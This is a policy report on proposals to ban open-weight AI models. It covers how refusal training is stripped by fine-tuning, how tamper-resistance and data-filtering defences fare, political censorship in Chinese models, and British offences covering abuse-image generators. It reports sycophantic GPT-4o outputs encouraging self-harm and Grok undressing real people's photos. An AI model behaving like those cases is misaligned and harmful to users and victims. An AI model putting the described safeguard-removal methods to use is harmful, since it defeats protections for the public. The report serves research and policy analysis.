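# Banning Open-Weight AI Models Because They Cannot Be Censored: Law and Policy

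## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and in what sense can it then not be censored?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own computers, change how it behaves and pass copies to others, all without the developer's supervision. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Developers commonly train such models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. Critics of open release therefore say these models cannot be censored, and some want governments to ban at least the dangerous ones. The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when US officials reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models.

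### What weights are and how a model runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. A weight is a number that records the strength of the connection between two units. California's AI safety law SB 53, in CounselStack's copy of the text, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

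The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the developer first runs an enormous body of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the output is wrong. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which already holds most of the knowledge the finished product will have. The developer then shapes the base model in post-training, which uses much less computing power. One method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. Another is to reward the model for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. The model's manner as a helpful assistant and its refusals come largely from post-training.

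Running the finished model takes much less computing power than training it and does not involve the developer at any step. A program loads the weights into memory and converts the user's request into numbers. It then passes these numbers through the model's layers to produce the answer one fragment at a time.

The files are also small for what they contain. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours of processor time on specialised chips. The resulting file holds 116.8 billion parameters in about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller model takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. However, some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device (Hedlin, *US Leadership on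 Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026).

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and put the weights online on July 27 (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Until July 27, Moonshot could still have decided not to release them.

### Open-weight, closed and open-source

Users reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface (API) that other software sends requests to. The weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but only through such a service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats public availability of the weights as what makes a model open, whatever else the developer shares or withholds.

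"Open-source" is a stricter term, although journalists and companies often use it for the same models. Open-source software comes with its human-readable code and a licence that places few conditions on users. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and training code private, and some add restrictive licence terms, as Meta does for Llama. People disagree about how much a developer must disclose to use the label. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, objects that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, allows secret training data. He argues that a neural network's training data is its source code. In a reply accompanying *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative calls equating the two a frequent misunderstanding.

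The quarrel matters little for a ban, because a person who wants to change what a model will do needs the weights but not the original data. Licence terms also give a developer little practical control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibits.

### Five points at which a developer can limit output

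A developer's earliest chance to limit what a model can do is the choice of training data. A model has trouble supplying knowledge it never acquired, so the developer can remove hazardous material from the text before pre-training begins. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, with particular attention to biosecurity. Every copy of the weights then has the same gap in knowledge. But filtering is imprecise, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether it can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to cyber defence.

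Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to decline certain requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The refusals are released with the weights, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes them as often easy to reverse for anyone who has those weights. How durable developers can make such safeguards is a separate research question.

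Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They are part of the product built around a model, such as ChatGPT, rather than the model itself, such as GPT-5. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but say the filter is trivial to switch off. OpenAI warned businesses adopting gpt-oss that some would have to add safeguards to match the protections in its own services.

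Developers can also monitor how closed models are used, because every request passes through servers that they or their partners operate. They can check who their customers are, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. When someone runs gpt-oss on a laptop, OpenAI doesn't receive the requests and has no account to close.

Last, a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and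 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because people have their own copies of it. They were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Of the five, the choice of training data survives release, and refusal training survives until somebody removes it. The developer loses the other three on the day of publication. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that after release it could neither add further protections nor revoke access.

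### What "cannot be censored" means

The phrase runs together three claims, and they are not equally true.

One sense in which an open-weight model cannot be censored is that users can remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The resulting models are usually called uncensored, as are models that were never trained to refuse. Users can even weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose. Other models have few refusals to remove. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times, without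 changing the weights.

Closed models have a milder form of the same weakness, since users regularly find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past their refusals. But the developer can soon block a jailbreak, and the developer's filters may catch what the model fails to refuse. Removing refusals exposes only information and abilities the model already has, so a model that is poor at chemistry stays poor at it.

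Another claim, that nobody can monitor or filter the use of a released model, is correct for a model on a private machine but much less so for one on rented computers. The largest models need so much hardware that users have a strong reason to rent. Inference providers, companies that run models on their own computers for paying users, can log requests, apply filters and refuse customers. In these cases, control passes from one developer to many separate intermediaries, which may or may not choose to use it.

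The remaining claim, that nobody can recall the copies, is the closest to being literally true. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, can delete a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates deletion as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter whose signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues against a ban but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

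Irreversibility also makes the other two problems worse. If someone works out a year after release how to strip a model's refusals cheaply, the method works on every copy, and the developer cannot stop people from using it.

### Political censorship is a separate matter

Some models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan's about 60%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Chinese models also gave wrong answers, with one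 describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests the rules are a cause, though Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

This censorship operates in two places. Part of it is a filter on the hosted service, which is not included when a user downloads the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents cases in which DeepSeek's API returned an error message instead of an answer. Another part is in the weights themselves. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the finished model and finds that their internal activity diverges sharply on topics sensitive in China. The same comparison on Meta's Llama 2 shows no such divergence.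 This is consistent with the sensitivity having entered during post-training, the stage that also produces safety refusals.

The two kinds of restriction nonetheless vary independently, so a model can be heavily censored on political topics but have weak safeguards against malicious requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures censorship by how closely a model's answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. In its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it named DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for comparable US models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

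Evidence conflicts on whether a Chinese model's political censorship carries over to models that others build from it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1's evasions carry over to models distilled from it, that is, trained on its outputs. The San Francisco company CTGT found that censorship did not carry over to a model it distilled from the later DeepSeek V4 Flash, as Albergotti reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026). CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why. Albergotti infers that other guardrails must come off as easily, which is plausible given the record on fine-tuning, but CTGT did not test it.

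The distinction matters to the policy debate because some officials worry that Chinese models carry Beijing's political restrictions, while others worry that they carry too few restrictions of any kind. A law written to address the first concern would not necessarily address the second.

### What a ban could cover

A ban is a legal prohibition, and people who call for one or oppose one often have different prohibitions in mind.

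| What the law would forbid | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Developers, and anyone who posts a modified version |
| Hosting weights, or running the model for customers | Hosting platforms, cloud companies and inference providers |
| Possessing weights, or running them privately | Everyone, including researchers and hobbyists |
| Using the model in business or government | Companies, public agencies and their contractors |
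| Dealing in models from a named country | Domestic users and intermediaries of those models, whatever the models can do |

Real proposals mix these. In August 2026, a Tech Policy Press commentary, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued for outlawing open-weight models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting platforms and cloud companies. That would cover both publishing and hosting dangerous models, whatever their origin. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes officials in Washington that summer weighing measures aimed specifically at Chinese models, including procurement restrictions and security warnings to discourage American companies from using them. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading controlled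 goods and technology with listed foreign organisations without a licence. It had not done so as of mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was also apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

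A law can also effectively ban publishing weights without mentioning them. If it required every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model, a company that had published the weights could never comply.

Since a developer cannot rely on the limits it put on a model once the weights are public, should the law forbid people to publish, host, possess or use such models? If so, which bans would prevent enough harm to outweigh their drawbacks, and could a government lawfully impose and enforce them?

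## Can the safeguards of a released model be made to last?

The case for a ban is much weaker if developers can publish weights with safeguards that stay in place, because a government could then require those safeguards and leave open release legal. The safeguards would only need to be hard enough to remove that most would-be wrongdoers lack the money, skill, computing power or data to do it. Researchers call this tamper resistance and often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which is a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

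### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training changes which requests a model will answer, but the knowledge from pre-training stays in the weights. Drawing on earlier research, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Someone who wants an uncensored model therefore only has to reverse a comparatively small amount of late training, without teaching the model anything new.

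The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that a few dozen training examples and minutes of work are enough to undo even the safeguards that researchers designed to resist tampering.

A model can lose its safeguards without becoming much worse at other tasks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Answers to harmful requests were graded from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The models were small by current standards, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the grade measures compliance rather than whether the answer would help anyone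 do harm. Still, the result is very clear evidence that these models' refusals can be removed.

A model's size gives its safeguards some protection, because fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. It also explains that this protection is limited, since one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals were available within months of its release. Policy should therefore consider how much money and effort it takes the most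 capable person willing to share a stripped model, since the next user needs almost none.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some defences are meant to make the safeguard itself harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks while training the model and rewards it for keeping its safeguards afterwards. In unlearning, the developer makes targeted changes to a finished model to remove particular knowledge.

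Defences against hostile fine-tuning look better in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers test them, the best last only around several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, and all 21 failed.

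The gap exists because developers can train a model only against attacks they have thought of, and most of these methods prepare for a narrow range of them. An attacker can try many and needs only one to work. Unlearning also seems to hide knowledge more than remove it. *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), cites several studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed it. In one case described by Tse and colleagues, ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject were enough.

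Researchers have not given up on this approach, and Casper and colleagues list several untried variations. They also say there may be fundamental limits to what any treatment after pre-training can remove. As of late 2026, no version of refusal training is tamper-resistant enough for a law to sensibly require it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, by filtering its training data. In the leading experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for what they removed from the training text.

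To build their filter, they compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous areas of biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to read the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

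The researchers measured the effect of the filtering with a test of biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On questions without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly wore away those defences, had no effect on the filtered models. The test also favoured the attacker, who received the same expert-chosen documents that the filter's word list came from.

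A later experiment by Rathi and Radford supports the same conclusion. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, contrary to a common worry that a model must be trained on dangerous material to recognise it.

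#### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Ten thousand steps is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already has a suitable set of texts could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of rented computing time.

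That proviso matters most. O'Brien and colleagues used documents and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and they infer from this that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise to assemble good material. Dangerous material may be even harder to collect than the harmless substitute they used. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, so this barrier is plausible and has not been demonstrated.

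Maiwald and colleagues tested whether leaving out viral data is a lasting safeguard for protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins as a chatbot learns from text. Developers often publish the weights of these models, and the makers of two prominent ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, used this safeguard. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This made them worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but left them about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning the models on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, with a small loss of ability on non-viral proteins. The cost rose steeply with model size.

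The two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to. In both, computing power was a trivial obstacle. The results differ because catalogues of viral proteins are public, while a good collection of texts on making a weapon is not. A filter therefore protects a released model roughly to the extent that the removed material is hard to find.

Filtering can also fail. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own research, which found the filtering ineffective. They cannot say why, because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was also the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release, so outsiders have little evidence of how the others would hold up.

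### Why it works better for pathogens than for programming

Filtering the training text works when the knowledge to be removed is precise and comes from a small, recognisable part of that text. Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens is an example, because few documents cover it and they share a specialised vocabulary. Most users will never notice that the model lacks this knowledge.

Filtering training data works poorly on tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can display these without any exact information, so no particular set of documents is responsible for them. They found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. Filtering has also proved difficult for very narrow scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report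 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Hacking is the hardest case for filtering training data. Finding a flaw to attack a program takes much the same skill as finding it to repair the program, and both depend on general programming ability. A developer who filtered out everything useful to an attacker would be left with a poor programming assistant, and programming is among the most valuable things these models do. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic scored each document for harmfulness and deleted those above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more harmful material but also more useful material. For weapons information, the company found a threshold that caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. It is unknown whether such a threshold exists for offensive hacking, and the overlap in skills is a reason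 to doubt it.

### When the user supplies what is missing

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the filtered models on them with and without the abstracts. The models did well when given the abstracts. People increasingly connect models to search tools, which can provide such documents without the user having to know where to look.

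Circuit breaking, an additional defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, helped here. Filtered models that had undergone it did badly even with the answer in the text. But circuit breaking is itself a post-training safeguard, and every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the attached abstracts.

It is less certain how much this undermines filtering in practice. Picking the right answer out of a paragraph is far easier than planning laboratory work from scattered papers, some of which may be wrong. Human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool can match a model that has the knowledge on complex tasks. Until someone runs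 one, it is fair to say that filtering stops a model from serving as a convenient expert adviser, but the model can still read and understand material the user supplies.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. The filtered model lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including the vaccine researcher, and training a second, complete model for trusted customers is very expensive. GRAM, a method from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, is meant to solve this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

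Before training, the developer adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive field, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The algorithm then adjusts the module every time but the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology collects mostly in the module. On ordinary text, the general weights learn as usual, and the algorithm occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's special ability in virology.

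Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that field, and one training run replaced five. In further tests, GRAM continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It even did better than filtering when half the training text had no label for its field, as would often happen in practice. But the removal in that test was far from complete. With the modules deleted, the model still predicted text in the sensitive fields as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

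With modular training, a developer could delete the sensitive modules from a model, publish the rest and keep the full model behind a controlled service. In a July 2026 statement denying that it wanted a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned modular training as something that might make them safer.

There is less evidence that the deletion would last than there is for filtering. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method mostly failed. But Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that one with more resources would recover part of the knowledge. They also found that larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size, but were still better than smaller restricted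 models at the subjects they were supposed to lack. That is a serious qualification, since a misuser cares about the model's absolute ability.

Nobody has yet used GRAM in a commercial model, and nobody knows whether the separation survives post-training. GRAM also shares filtering's main weakness. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. In the experiment, the cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from security research papers, but the model's general programming ability stayed in the main network.

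### Closed models fail too, but their developers can repair them

The safeguards of closed models also fail, which narrows their advantage over open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding a model text designed to get around its safeguards. The figure comes from developers' own reports on models released up to July 2025, and it had been falling slowly. One public contest collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Separate filters don't stop every attack, since people have found ways around them that take few resources. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes override its refusals in much the same way as with open weights.

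Open and closed models differ only in degree in how well they stop a determined person from getting a forbidden answer today. They differ more in what happens after someone breaks the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, but an attacker who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model never has to do it again.

This advantage depends on the developer noticing the problem and choosing to act. A jailbreak that its users keep to themselves can work for a long time. Even so, the possibility of repair justifies treating open and closed releases differently. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it after modification, and therefore count it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

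### How firmly the three claims hold

Users can remove the refusals of every open-weight model that researchers have seriously tested, and no defence now available prevents this. Developers can still withhold some specialised knowledge by leaving it out of the training data, and can make it laborious to restore, at least where the relevant texts are scarce. They have no comparable protection for hacking and other skills that grow out of general ability. Developers could therefore comply with a rule that required careful filtering of pathogen research, but not, at present, with one that required permanent refusals.

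Whatever the developer does in training, the claim that nobody can monitor or filter use still holds for models run on private machines. It is weaker for rented machines, and how many users have to rent depends on hardware prices, which could change.

The claim that nobody can recall the copies is the strongest. Researchers have proposed encrypting the weights or tying them to particular chips, so that a model runs only with the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of leading models. According to Casper and colleagues, one form, in which the model computes on encrypted data, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. They add that a model locked in this way would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

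## What have uncensored image models done, and how has the law answered?

Developers also publish the weights of models that generate pictures or videos from written descriptions. As with language models, anyone can fine-tune these and run them in private. Offenders have used them to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. This harm is already documented, while much of the debate about open-weight models concerns harm that might happen. Britain has responded with an offence that applies to some models as well as to the pictures they produce.

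### How much abuse imagery is AI-made?

The main counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. It identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The IWF reported that some of the children were under two.

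That comparison makes the trend look smoother than it is. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14% on 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Still images therefore fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. The 2026 figure for images is a steep rise from that low year, but if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the full-year total will also be far above 2024's.

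IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing realistic AI-made material, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. One report can contain many pictures, so reports could grow by 154% in a year when pictures and videos together grew by 14%. Realistic AI imagery was a small part of the IWF's work, appearing in roughly one in 600 of the 311,610 reports of child abuse material the charity confirmed in 2025.

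All these figures are probably too low. Analysts label an image as AI-made if, for example, they see obvious mistakes in it or the victim says so, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). As the mistakes disappear, more AI images will pass for photographs. The IWF also cannot count images that never leave their maker's computer, and open-weight models allow this kind of private use.

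These totals don't show how much of the material came from open-weight models, because the IWF's headline figures don't include which model made each image, and it is rarely possible to tell from the image itself. Other evidence points to the role of open models. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders taking off-the-shelf models and training them on large collections of abuse imagery, or on pictures of one particular child. To do this through a developer's fine-tuning service, offenders would have to upload the pictures to the developer, so they have an obvious reason to prefer weights they can hold themselves. The IWF also found an anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Open-weight models are clearly an important source of this imagery, but it is unknown how much of it would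 never have existed without them.

Many of the children in AI-made sexual abuse imagery are real. According to the factsheet, offenders make images of children they know and of children whose abuse is already on record, and they use AI imagery to groom and blackmail. In 2025 the IWF put 65% of AI-generated videos in Category A, the most severe class in British law. In the first half of 2026, British under-18s made 420 reports of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These include images altered with ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

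### From a general model to an abuse model

Several people usually stand between the developer and the abusive picture. The developer trains a general image model and publishes the weights. Somebody else fine-tunes it on pictures of a certain kind or of a certain person, which produces either a complete new model or a small file that works only with the original. That person may keep the result, sell it to other offenders or post it on a hosting platform. The user who makes the images may have done none of the technical work.

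Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard for language models, but it is less promising here because these offenders already have the material that a filter would remove and can fine-tune a model on it. Developers still have good reason to keep abuse images out of the training data, since offenders would not need to fine-tune a model already trained on them.

The trade in models of real adults has been far more open. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, mostly on the hosting platform Civitai. About 96% of those people were women. Civitai banned models of real people that May, under pressure from payment companies. A platform can therefore shut down a large public market when it has a reason to, but copies people have already downloaded still work.

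### Grok and the advantage of having an operator

A closed model can be used to do much the same harm. Users of the social network X can summon Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in a public post. From late December 2025, many of them asked it to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. These users did not have to download a model or remove its refusals, because xAI's safeguards did not block the requests.

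In January 2026, as governments protested and the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. If xAI had released the weights of that image model, people running their own copies could have ignored these restrictions.

In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the offence did not come into force until February 6, 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing, credits the Grok controversy with prompting ministers to act.

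Catching individual users has been harder than changing the service. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, dependence on the platform for data, and national borders have hindered investigations of Grok-generated images. If the model ran on a private machine, police would have no platform from which to request data.

### The British offence that covers models

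British law already prohibited making, possessing and distributing sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but not the models that offenders had adapted to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." such images. The Act calls such a thing a CSA image-generator and also prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so model weights qualify, and the word "facilitating" makes it hard to argue that a supplementary file falls outside the law because it does nothing on its own.

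This is the most far-reaching kind of ban, a ban on possession, but it covers only a narrow class of models. As of late August 2026, the government had not yet brought it into force.

Whether a model is illegal depends on what it was made or adapted for. A general open-weight image model is not illegal merely because offenders can or do misuse it. The factsheet gives the same reading and says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. A person who fine-tunes the general model on abuse imagery commits the offence, as does anyone who knowingly keeps or passes on the result.

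The difficult cases lie between these. Someone might strip the restrictions from an image model so that it will produce any sort of pornography, and offenders might then use it. Prosecutors would have to show that the model was adapted to make sexual images of children, which its maker would deny. The Act has a defence for people who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the generator was, but they must prove it, and it applies only to possessing or supplying one. Anyone who makes or adapts a generator has to rely on the wording of the offence itself. Courts will have to decide how far a model's training images, its description and where its maker advertised it prove its purpose.

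### The broader rule on nudification tools

A separate offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers nudification tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. It forbids making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply anything for use as a generator of such images, but not possessing it. The offence has been in force since June 29, 2026, and carries up to three years in prison.

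A supplier commits this offence if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the thing was made or supplied for that use. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) presents the clause as a ban on nudification tools, but the clause does not list products or require the supplier to admit to an intention. It would plainly cover an app advertised with before-and-after pictures. It most likely would not cover a general image model with thousands of ordinary uses, although a court could consider how the model's publisher promoted it.

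Suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making intimate images without consent, but publishing open weights could make this harder to prove. The operator of a hosted service can point to filters, monitoring and closed accounts. Someone who publishes weights can take steps only before release, and users can undo most of them. A prosecutor might therefore argue that keeping the weights private was itself a reasonable step. If a court agreed, the offence would in effect ban publishing the weights of any image model that a reasonable person would regard as a nudification tool. Other image models would be unaffected, because their publishers would not need the defence. The offence is still very new, and the Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared in October.

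The government is also considering whether to go further. On December 2, 2026, it opened a call for evidence on emerging forms of online image abuse (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026).

### Hosting platforms and safety testers

Under both British offences, a hosting platform is not liable for storing a user's file if it did not know that the file was an illegal generator and removes it promptly once it does know. These provisions do not oblige a platform to search its collection, so a model posted under an innocuous name could stay up until somebody complains. A platform that ignores a specific, credible complaint loses the protection, and its directors may be personally liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The Act also creates a more serious offence, with up to ten years in prison, for people who run or moderate an internet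 service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. This offence had not come into force by late August either.

A safety tester who asks a model for an illegal image, to see whether it will produce one, has made an illegal image if the model complies. The offences have defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but none covers an AI company checking its own product. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, therefore proposed a testing defence for child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Under the final Act, ministers can make regulations that let organisations they authorise carry out such tests, and the authorisation can extend to possessing abuse-image generators for the purpose.

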